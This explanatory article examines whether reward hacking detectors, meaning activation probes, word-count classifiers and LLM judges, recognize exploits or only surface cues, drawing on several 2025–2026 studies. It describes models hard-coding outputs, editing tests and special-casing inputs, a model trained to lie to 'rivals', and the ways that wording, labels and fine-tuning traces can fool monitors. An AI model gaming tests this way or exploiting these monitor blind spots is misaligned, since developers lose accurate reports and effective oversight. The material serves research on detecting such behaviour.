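# Do reward hacking detectors recognize the concept or only its surface tokens?

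## What is a reward hacking detector, and what would recognizing the concept mean?

Reward hacking is behaviour that satisfies a scoring signal without accomplishing the intended task. It is best known from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many answers and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that score well. Developers train large language models this way on programming and other work that a computer can grade. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that because the grade covers only part of what the developer wants, training strengthens behaviour that violates the grade's purpose just as it strengthens a real solution. Models also game tests after training, and *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from eleven public datasets, applies the term to both cases.

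A reward hacking detector scores each piece of a model's work for how likely it is to be a hack. Some detectors take the transcript as input, and others take the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes. Developers want them because automatic graders can be exploited. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *Terminal Wrench* that an agent could get past more than 15% of the checkers in one benchmark they reviewed without solving the task as intended. Several detectors now score close to perfect on their creators' own test data. A detector could score this well by responding to the exploit itself, or by responding to words, formats and sources that happened to accompany exploits in its training data.

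### One task, four solutions

Suppose a model must write a program that reads a list of whole numbers and prints the second-largest distinct value. The model can see a test file with two cases: the program should print 7 for "4 9 7" and 2 for "5 5 2". The model earns the reward if the program passes both. The developer also keeps hidden tests with other lists to check whether the program works in general.

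| Solution | What the model writes | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Removes duplicates, sorts, prints the second value from the top | Pass | Pass |
| Hard-coding | Looks the input up in a two-line table and prints 7 or 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Editing the tests | Prints the first number in the list and changes the expected values in the test file to 4 and 5 | Pass | Fail |
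| Special-casing | Sorts without removing duplicates, and adds a branch that prints 2 when the input is "5 5 2" | Pass | Fail on other lists whose largest value repeats |

Each dishonest row is an exploit type, meaning one way of reward hacking. The types follow *HACKTRACE*, in which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, under prompts that permitted shortcuts. Test editing, hard-coding and special-casing made up nearly all the hacks. Another type, evaluation bypass, was rare and covers tricks such as ending the program early with a success code. The types are not always easy to tell apart. A human auditor of 305 attempts agreed with the dataset on whether an attempt was a shortcut in 97% of cases, but on the exact type in only 78.5%. Hard-coding and special-casing were among the pairs most often confused.

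Bercovich and colleagues give a longer list, sorting the exploits of command-line agents into eleven categories, from writing programs that pass every test but contain no real logic to replacing system binaries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types. Other work extends the term beyond coding. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers three behaviours under the label "reward hacking": exploiting a coding grader, flattering the user in medical chat, and gaming a score when writing biographies. The six behaviour categories in *RH-Detect* also range from padded prose to tampering with the grader.

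Reward hacking is harder to separate from honest work. A policy text in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking as any approach that would fail on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment. Read literally, that definition includes honest bugs. The labelling instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) are more careful. They exempt ordinary code that is wrong or incomplete, debugging prints, and memoization (storing results to avoid computing them twice). Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with a mechanical rule they tried on 319 solutions. The rule flagged programs that failed on hidden inputs while printing a constant, nothing, or an answer from the visible tests. It flagged 119 programs, but an AI judge confirmed only 82 of them as hacks.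 The rest were honest programs that crashed, ran out of time or had a bug.

Success doesn't reliably separate hacks from legitimate attempts either. A model that empties the test file and still fails has tried to cheat, and Jiang and colleagues label such attempts as positive. They also found 150 attempts that special-cased the visible inputs but passed the hidden tests because the rest of the program was sound. Whether something is a hack therefore depends on how the model's actions relate to what the developer wanted, and that relation may not appear in any single line of a transcript.

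### Probes on activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has a vector of numbers, its activation. In Qwen3-8B there are 36 layers and each vector has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector, h, and turns it into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

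The probe multiplies each entry of h by its own weight in w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

Training a probe does not change the language model. The researcher collects activations from labelled examples, with y = +1 for hacks and y = −1 for honest work, and uses logistic regression to find the w and b that minimize the sum of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) over all examples. Each term is large when the probe strongly favors the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from memorizing its examples, and they give the rarer class more weight. Because nothing in this procedure refers to exploits, it finds whatever direction best separates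 the two sets of activations, and what that direction represents depends on how the sets differ.

A detector has to reduce the hundreds of tokens in a response to one score. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a smaller number of active features. A probe then scores every token at several layers. The method averages these scores over the tokens, then over the layers, and classifies the response as a hack if the result is at least 0.5. The probe's training labels record which of two fine-tuned versions of the model wrote the text, one trained on reward hacking examples and the other on ordinary instructions. The probe therefore learns to distinguish the two models' text, which may not be the same as distinguishing hacks from honest answers.

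Averaging token scores can hide a short exploit. If eight tokens in a 600-token response score 0.95 and the other 592 score 0.05, the mean is 0.062, barely above the 0.05 of a response with nothing suspicious in it. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a rule called MultiMax, which averages only the eight highest token scores and would give this response 0.95. However, eight stray high-scoring tokens can then cause an honest response to be flagged.

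### Detectors that see only the text

The simplest text-based detector counts words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each word in a document a value that rises with how often the word occurs there and falls with how many other documents contain it. A word like "the" gets almost no value, while "hardcoded" gets a high one. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, using the same formula as a probe but with word values in place of activations. Jiang and colleagues use up to 200,000 single words and two-word sequences from the final code and tests. Such a detector has no representation of what the program does, so it is a useful baseline for how much reward hacking can be detected from vocabulary alone.

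A trained encoder is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained one with about 14 million parameters, which is small by current standards, on the command-line sessions of *Terminal Wrench*. They trained it so that the distance between two sessions reflects how much they differ on three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent got the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its prompt had told it to hack. A logistic regression then computes the score from the 128 numbers in each session's vector. The paper calls this last step a linear probe, but its input comes from the transcript rather than the internal state of the agent that wrote it, so it belongs with the text-based detectors here.

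The third kind is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the transcript and a question. Bercovich and colleagues ask GPT-5.4 for a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Quan and colleagues ask for a probability from 0 to 100. Jiang and colleagues ask Qwen3-8B a yes-or-no question and take the difference between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No". A judge needs no labelled hacks because it has already learned some concept of cheating from its general training. Judges are also expensive. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that one call to a strong judge costs about a cent, and one pass through their encoder about a ten-thousandth of that.

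### AUROC and the cost of false alarms

Papers in this field often report two metrics. AUROC, often written AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest example; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TPR at 5% FPR (true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate) is the share of hacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of honest examples.

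A detector might score five hacks at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and twenty honest answers at 0.85, 0.70 and, for the other eighteen, below 0.50. The top two hacks score higher than all twenty honest answers, and the other three score higher than eighteen each. The hack therefore scores higher in 94 of the 100 possible pairs of a hack and an honest answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. At a 5% FPR, only one of the twenty honest answers can be flagged, so the threshold must lie above 0.70. Only two of the five hacks score that high, so the same detector has a TPR at 5% FPR of 0.40.

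Gaps of that size occur in practice. When Bercovich and colleagues removed all of the agents' commentary, leaving only commands and their results, their judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92, while its TPR at 5% FPR fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Reporting only the AUROC would have made the change look small.

Even a 5% false positive rate produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts when the prompt was neutral and the test file was locked. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would contain nine hacks, and a detector with a true positive rate of 0.82 would catch about seven of them while raising about fifty false alarms.

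AUROC can also overstate a detector's ability, depending on which examples it compares. Quan and colleagues warn that pooling several datasets raises a detector's score for ranking the easy hacks in one dataset above the easy honest answers in another, so they also report an average over datasets. Jiang and colleagues compare hacks only with honest attempts at the same programming problem, so a detector can't score higher just by identifying problems where cheating is more likely.

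### A test with two sides

We can't tell from these numbers what a detector has learned, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their vocabulary. A sharper test is whether the detector responds as someone who understood the exploit would. For example, two models might submit the same hard-coded two-line table for the number task. One labels it with the comment "hard-coded outputs for the visible tests", while the other names it "cache" and comments that it holds precomputed values for speed. A detector that recognizes the exploit should flag both. It should not flag an honest program with the comment "general algorithm, no hard-coded outputs, hidden tests should pass", even though that comment is full of words that usually go with cheating.

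To show that it recognizes the concept, a detector must catch reward hacking in unfamiliar wording and leave honest work unflagged, both at the same threshold. Otherwise, it could meet the first requirement by flagging everything and the second by flagging nothing.

Ordinary test data is a weak test of either half. In the attempts that Jiang and colleagues collected with a locked test file, 93% of the cheating solutions contain a comment naming the shortcut. A detector that only spotted those comments could catch most of the hacks.

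A detector should stay silent when there is no hack, and Belenky and colleagues report results that bear on this. They ran GPT-5.4 as a judge on ordinary honest sessions and got a median suspicion score of 0.05. On sessions where the prompt had told the agent to hack but the dataset records no hack, the median was 0.94. They argue that the judge is right to flag these sessions because the reasoning in them is full of adversarial talk. That may be fair for a monitor of bad intentions, but for a detector of exploits the result looks like a false alarm. It is hard to say how bad a false alarm it is, because about half of these sessions in the full dataset earned no reward, and some of those may be failed attempts to hack, which a judge ought to flag. The high median could come largely from that half.

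### Three possible answers

A detector that does well on familiar data may have learned a general concept of reward hacking, a collection of separate exploit types, or surface cues. These three possibilities lead to different predictions.

| What the detector has learned | An exploit type it never saw | A known exploit in new words | Honest work in suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general concept | Fires | Fires | Silent |
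| A patchwork of exploit types | Mostly misses | Fires | Silent |
| Surface cues | Fires only if the cues recur | Misses | Fires |

A real detector can respond to both the concept and its surface tokens, and there is some support for each. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) offers a candidate for the general concept. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, alike in length and phrasing, in which one sentence describes an illegitimate shortcut and the other does not. They averaged the difference in activations across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, without using any labelled hacks. In two small models learning to code by reinforcement learning, that direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Coding vocabulary is unlikely to explain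 this, since the sentence pairs contained none. But the only exploit in the experiment was rewriting the test function, so the result does not show whether a general notion of shortcuts also matches other types of exploit. A rewritten test function is also plainly visible in the output, so the direction could be responding to that text, which the three style controls do not rule out.

Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to detect shortcuts, naming both hard-coded outputs and weakened tests as examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.995 when the test file was locked and the models being judged could only hard-code or special-case. Its AUROC was only 0.672 when the file was editable and 98% of the hacks changed the tests. A gap that wide suggests that Qwen3-8B recognizes particular kinds of shortcut rather than the general concept. But detecting a weakened test requires comparing two versions of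 a file, which may be harder for a small model than spotting a printed answer.

There may be no general concept to find. Reward hacks are grouped by a definition that refers to the developer's intention, and they need not have anything in common inside the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a poorly secured environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of an arithmetic puzzle with an editable checker, describes attacking the checker and changing the puzzle into an easier one as two "qualitatively distinct strategies". *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks three constructs, each with its own direction in the model's activations: judging whether an answer is correct, predicting whether it will score, and reasoning about how to exploit the difference.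 A model that rewrites a test file might engage all three, while one that flatters a patient may only predict what scores well.

In the locked-file condition, Jiang and colleagues told the model that printing the expected outputs would count as success. They label the result a hack because the designer wanted a general program, which is sensible for a dataset. But a model that accepts the prompt's definition of success is following instructions, so its activations need not represent cheating.

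If the exploit types share no internal concept, missing an unfamiliar type does not show that a detector relies only on surface wording. The detector may have learned every type in its training data correctly and still have no basis for recognizing a new one. Only rewording examples of a type it was trained on can distinguish this failure from reliance on wording.

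## How do surface cues get into a detector?

Training rewards a detector for using any feature that separates hacks from honest work, even one unrelated to hacking. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. They argue that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts.

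Logistic regression shows how it happens. Training lowers the sum of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) in small steps, and at each step every example pushes the weight on feature j by an amount proportional to

y · h_j · σ(−y(w · h + b))

The last factor is close to 1 when the classifier gets the example badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. Summed over the examples, the pushes raise the weight if the feature is larger in hacks than in honest work, regardless of the feature's other properties. Once the classifier can sort most examples correctly using an easy cue, the remaining pushes are weak, so a subtler feature, such as a mismatch between the program and the task, gains little weight.

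Reward hacking datasets contain many surface cues because the hacks and the honest examples are rarely produced the same way. Spontaneous hacks can be too rare to collect in bulk, so researchers instruct a model to hack or fine-tune one until it does, and they often take the honest examples from another source.

### Prompts that ask for the hack

To build *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues appended an excerpt to each task that told the agent to look for ways past the checker. They ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks and, after a second round, kept 331 tasks and 3,632 hacks. Their honest baselines are 2,352 successful sessions in which the agent never saw the excerpt. The excerpt alone is therefore enough to distinguish the original hacks from the honest baselines.

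Belenky and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, on the first two actions of each session. Its AUROC was about 0.97, as high as the GPT-5.4 judge's on full transcripts. The classifier doesn't need an exploit in its input, because the excerpt is in the first message.

Bercovich and colleagues also released a sanitized version of the hacks. A language model deleted the excerpt and rewrote the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking, while keeping the commands and their results. Belenky and colleagues found that many references survived. They searched for phrases such as "red team" and "QA agent", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether an agent's messages revealed that it had an assigned adversarial role. A message mentioning an "authorized Red Team QA Agent" counted as a leak, but a plan to "cheat the test" did not, because it describes what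 the agent is doing rather than what it was told to do.

The check flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 sanitized hacks, or 34.3%. It flagged only 2 of 2,378 sessions in which the agent had received the excerpt but the dataset records no hack. Belenky and colleagues dropped the flagged sessions and trained their encoder on the remaining 7,114.

The 34.3% figure depends on the filter's accuracy. Belenky and colleagues preferred discarding clean sessions to keeping contaminated ones, which may have inflated the figure. They also tuned the filter on the sessions without hacks, assuming that agents in those sessions seldom mention their assignment, and did not check a sample by hand. If that assumption is wrong, the tuning may have made the filter miss real leaks.

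Even if this filter worked perfectly, a detector could still rely on words about bypassing the checker, which the filter deliberately keeps. The sanitizing step may also have added a cue. A language model rephrased the prose in every hack and in none of the honest sessions, so any habitual phrasing it has would help a detector separate the two classes.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the leak by drawing hacks and honest attempts from the same prompts. They also collected new attempts using prompts without the sentences that permitted shortcuts, and their existing detectors scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on these attempts. The detectors evidently do not depend on that permission, although the new attempts with a locked test file included only 37 hacks.

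### Labels that follow the source

Wilhelm and colleagues label their monitor's training text by which of two fine-tuned versions of the model wrote it. The versions are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. One was trained on *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of answers that game a stated metric, and the other on Stanford's Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. At test time both adapters respond to identical prompts, so the monitor can't infer the label from the prompt. But in training, an honest answer from the hack-trained adapter is still labeled a hack, so the monitor may have learned to recognize the adapter rather than the hacking.

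There is good reason to think a classifier could do this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with the same models before fine-tuning. It measured the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged it over 10,000 samples. The average difference still revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it decoded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations during unrelated chats produced text resembling the training data.

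A probe could detect such a trace regardless of the answer's content. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector δ to every activation, the probe's sum changes from w · h + b to w · h + w · δ + b. Every token from that adapter then scores higher by w · δ, whether the answer is honest or a hack. None of the 33 models was a reward hacking adapter, so it is not known whether Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor works this way.

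The monitor's own tests do not settle whether it detects reward hacking or traces of the fine-tuning data. The tests used additional adapters, kept out of the monitor's training, that were trained on 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking examples, with Alpaca data as the rest. In Falcon, Llama and Qwen models, the monitor's average score rose with the share of reward hacking data, though it levelled off in Qwen. A detector of reward hacking should show this pattern, but so should a detector of the fine-tuning data, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also found that mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removes the trace.

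Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgment of each answer. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall R (the share of hacks flagged) as 2PR / (P + R). For direct answers, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on the adapters with 5% reward hacking data and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the fully hack-trained ones. However, a monitor can have a high F1 without being able to tell hacks from honest answers. If 90% of an adapter's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Comparing honest answers and hacks from the same adapter would be more informative. Jiang and colleagues can do the equivalent because they label each attempt by what it contains, and all the attempts come from one model.

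### Templates, length and the labelling procedure

A detector can also pick up on the habits of the people who built its dataset. Quan and colleagues warn that when training and test examples come from a random split of one source, a detector can rely on recurring templates, formatting conventions and traces of how the labels were made. This won't show up in the test score, because the test examples have the same traits.

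In their benchmark, they label a transcript from the arithmetic puzzles of *Countdown-Code* as a hack exactly when the expression `sorted(used_numbers)` is missing from the rewritten test file. The label is sensible, because that expression checks whether the solution uses the right numbers. But a detector could find every hack in the set just by checking whether that string is missing. Pooling datasets with different hack rates adds another cue. In *CheatBench*, one of the eleven datasets, 19% of the usable sessions are hacks, compared with about half in the others, so a detector trained on the pool could learn to give a lower score to anything that looks like a *CheatBench* transcript.

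Jiang and colleagues measured how well some trivial cues rank hacks above honest attempts at the same problem:

| Cue used alone | AUROC, test file editable | AUROC, test file locked |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt passes the visible tests | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Number of the final turn | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Length of the final turn | 0.22 | 0.58 |

An AUROC of 0.22 for length is as useful to a detector as one of 0.78, because the detector can give length a negative weight. Hacks tend to be shorter when the test file is editable, perhaps because emptying a file takes only a few tokens. When the file is locked, most hacks pass the visible tests and most honest attempts fail, so a detector could learn to recognize success. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by comparing only attempts that passed. Their activation probes still scored at least 0.993 in the locked condition, so those probes cannot be detecting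 success.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' earlier probes learned surface cues from faulty labels. In the first round of labelling, they showed their AI judge only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped very short solutions. Everything else was labelled honest, including failed hacks and many attempts that emptied the test file without offering a solution. When they corrected the labels, the AUROC of a detector built on averaged and last-token activations fell from 0.995 to 0.977 in the locked condition, and they concluded that it had partly learned to detect whether an attempt passes. It had also learned from the faulty labels to rank attempts that emptied the test file below honest failures, with an AUROC of 0.16. MultiMax, which averages only the highest token scores, reached 0.80 on the same attempts after training on the same labels, so the way a detector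 combines tokens affects which cues it learns.

Information about the labelling procedure also leaked into a simpler detector. The detector looked only at edits to the test file, so it should have scored 0.5 when the file was locked, but an early version scored 0.883. One of its features had a value only for attempts that the AI judge had examined, and every unexamined attempt was labelled honest. When Jiang and colleagues removed the feature, the score dropped to exactly 0.5.

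Comments in the code are a more obvious cue, and a detector that reads activations instead of text can still pick them up. Jiang and colleagues took activations on solutions with a locked test file and translated them into the words the activations most favored. "Hardcoded", "testData" and "expected" were stronger in hacks, while "candidate", "iterate" and "current" were stronger in honest attempts. A classifier using 19 tokens from this translation reached an AUROC of 0.988, slightly above the 0.978 of a full activation probe on the same attempts. Nearly all of these hacks contain a comment naming the shortcut, so Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this vocabulary to the code's own words.

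### When two labels agree on every example

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a formal account of what goes wrong in such cases. It studies probes meant to read the truth from a deceptive model's activations. The model plays a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

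| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer. Training a probe on only these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels whether the target is the secret bit or the prescribed answer, and it produces the same w and b. Nothing in the training data can show whether the result is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

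Rival trials tell the two readings apart. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one whose bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for the truth is

A(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0, so the positive and negative examples change places:

A(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

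Either s₁ is larger, or s₀ is larger, or they tie, so the three probabilities add up to one and

A(truth) + A(prescribed) = 1

A probe that fails badly at detecting the truth on these trials must do equally well at detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals a falsehood, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Each prompt randomly assigned letters to the two answers, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials over three training runs, which by the identity above means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 for the truth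 in all three runs.

The second score shows that a linear probe could still read the secret bit, though the first score alone might suggest that the model had erased or hidden the truth. Jayabahu is cautious about concluding more, for two reasons. The mixed probe saw labelled rival trials but also had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

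A variant of the game, in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, partly addresses the second concern. The mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but when the model had to infer the bit, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe was not just copying a prompt token. However, Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in this variant and instead used one that only followed an instruction to deceive.

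When two features always coincide in the training data, a probe can learn to track either one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials, with no inversion. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on one Llama model under a single system prompt. One probe was trained on ally trials from that prompt and the other on ally trials from a different prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so more ally trials would not have revealed a difference between them. On the same rival trials, however, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

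### A word in every training hack

The same argument applies to a reward hacking detector if every hack in its training data contains the word "hardcoded" and no honest example does. Training it to detect hacks is then the same computation as training it to detect the word. If the test set contains only hacks without the word and honest work with it, the detector's AUROC for hacks and its AUROC for the word again add up to one.

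What the detector does there depends on how strongly the activations represent each feature. Suppose the word contributes a feature with value +u in every training hack and −u in every honest example, and the exploit contributes another with values +v and −v. Both features always point to the same label, so training can't prefer one for being more accurate. The usual penalty on large squared weights decides, and it makes the weights proportional to u and v, since that reaches a given score at the lowest penalty. If the word is twice as strong, with u = 2 and v = 1, the scores before the sigmoid are, up to a common factor:

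| Example | Word's part | Exploit's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack with the word | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| Hack without the word | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Honest work with the word | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Honest work without the word | −4 | −1 | −5 |

The detector is right on all data like its training set and wrong on both of the other groups. With u = 1 and v = 2, it would be right on all four groups. In real data, the surface cue and the exploit seldom coincide so perfectly. For instance, a few hacks in Jiang and colleagues' locked-file data lack a telltale comment, and training on them pushes the detector somewhat toward using the exploit as well.

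In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues compare hacks with honest baselines, and the labels "the agent hacked" and "the prompt told the agent to hack" agree on all 5,984 sessions. Belenky and colleagues separated the two labels by adding sessions in which the prompt told the agent to hack but no hack was recorded. In their cleaned data the labels agree on only 67% of sessions, so a detector can no longer do well just by recognizing that someone asked for a hack.

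Activation probes that flag malicious prompts, a related kind of detector, can rely heavily on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they had trained on, but a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases came close. The probes could therefore have been relying on wording. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset.

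When GPT-4o rephrased a subset of those harmless prompts to also change their form, the false alarm rate fell to 17% or less. The probes had largely learned how the malicious datasets phrased their requests. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of safe questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Content still had some effect, since the probes flagged almost all of the original malicious prompts but a smaller majority of the harmless versions that kept the same form.

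## How is a detector tested on exploit types it never saw?

A detector that relies on surface cues can do well on any test data that contain the same cues. Researchers can make the test harder by withholding one exploit type from training and checking whether the detector still catches it. Repeating this for each exploit type, or "mode", is called a leave-one-mode-out test.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows that an ordinary test can overstate how well a detector handles attack types it never saw. Its text classifier detects prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, where every type of attack appeared in both training and test data. Its accuracy was 75.5% when three types were missing from training.

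### The procedure

1. Fix the list of exploit types and label every hack.
2. Set some tasks aside for testing, and keep all attempts at them out of training.
3. Remove every hack of one type from the training data.
4. Train the detector on the rest, and choose its layer, threshold and stopping point without looking at the removed type.
5. Compare its scores for hacks of that type on the test tasks with its scores for honest attempts at the same tasks.
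6. Put the type back, remove the next one, and repeat.
7. Report the result for each type beside that of a reference detector that trained on all types.

How completely an exploit type is withheld from training depends on the labels. Bercovich and colleagues let a session belong to several exploit categories, so withholding a category means dropping every session that carries its label. Withholding their most common category, programs with no real logic, removes 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks (62%). Jiang and colleagues give each hack a single category. They point out that their test therefore measures generalization to a new category, not to behaviour that never occurs alongside the training types. Labelling errors also leave some of the withheld type in the training data. For example, if the labeller mistakes some hard-coding for special-casing, those examples remain when hard-coding is withheld.

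An LLM judge's prompt must also contain no worked examples of the withheld exploit type. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) removes the withheld family of attacks from both the training data and the prompt examples. It also withholds honest sessions recorded on the machines where those attacks took place. Otherwise, a detector might train on only honest sessions from a machine and learn to treat the machine itself as a sign of honesty.

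### Choosing settings without the withheld type

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the researcher usually has the test results at hand. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied image classifiers tested on kinds of pictures absent from their training. They argue that choosing settings on the test data is unsound, and that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that, on a benchmark of colored digits, most of the gains from specialized training methods vanished once researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings.

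This mistake is easy to make with probes. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts, withholding one dataset at a time. On one withheld dataset, a probe reading the last token of the user's message caught 71% of attacks, and a probe reading the final token of the whole prompt caught 29%. On another, they caught 43% and 65%, respectively. Choosing the better position for each dataset after seeing the results would give 71% and 65%, but neither probe did that well on both.

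One sound alternative is to choose settings on a held-back part of the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, held back 20% of their training data to choose a layer. Most layers scored close to 1.0 on that data, so the scores were little help in choosing between them. They chose the layer closest to the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the best score.

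Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe another option: repeating the leave-one-out test inside the training data. With four exploit types and special-casing withheld, the researcher would train on two of the remaining three types, test on the third, and repeat until each of the three had been tested once. The researcher would then pick the layer with the best average score and train the final detector on all three types. This takes three extra training runs per candidate layer, which requires little compute for a linear probe. The method assumes that the unseen type differs from the known types about as much as they differ from each other.

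The test also needs a rule for setting the detector's threshold. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across withheld datasets, so tuning it on each one would make the detector look far more reliable than it is. Kale and Vishwanath also test a threshold that flags 1% of the normal traffic in a new application. Setting it requires no examples of attacks, so a developer could set a threshold for reward hacking the same way, using only examples of honest work. Quan and colleagues avoid choosing when to stop training by making one pass over the data and testing the resulting detector.

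### Why tasks must not cross the split

Suppose the training data contain many honest solutions to the second-largest-number task, and the test data contain a hard-coded table for the same task. A detector could memorize what the honest solutions look like and flag anything different. It would then flag the hard-coded table and give honest test solutions low scores without having learned anything about exploits.

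Jiang and colleagues prevent this by training on 375 programming problems and testing on 315 others. Quan and colleagues compare hashes, short codes computed from each prompt's text, to make sure no identical prompt appears in both the training and test sets. This matters because several datasets in their benchmark pair a hack and an honest answer to the same prompt. They acknowledge that the check misses paraphrases.

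### Why pooled AUROC can mislead

It is possible to calculate how much pooling distorts the AUROC, the problem that Quan and colleagues warn about. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in medical prediction, gives a formula that separates comparisons within a group from comparisons between groups. For two datasets A and B, let a be the share of all hacks that come from A, and c the share of all honest examples that come from A. Then

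pooled AUROC = a·c·AUROC(A, A) + (1 − a)(1 − c)·AUROC(B, B) + a(1 − c)·AUROC(A, B) + (1 − a)c·AUROC(B, A)

where AUROC(A, B) compares hacks from A with honest examples from B. As a constructed example, take a detector that gives everything from A a score of 0.8 and everything from B a score of 0.3. Within each dataset it is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. But if A supplies 80% of the hacks and 20% of the honest examples, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.80.

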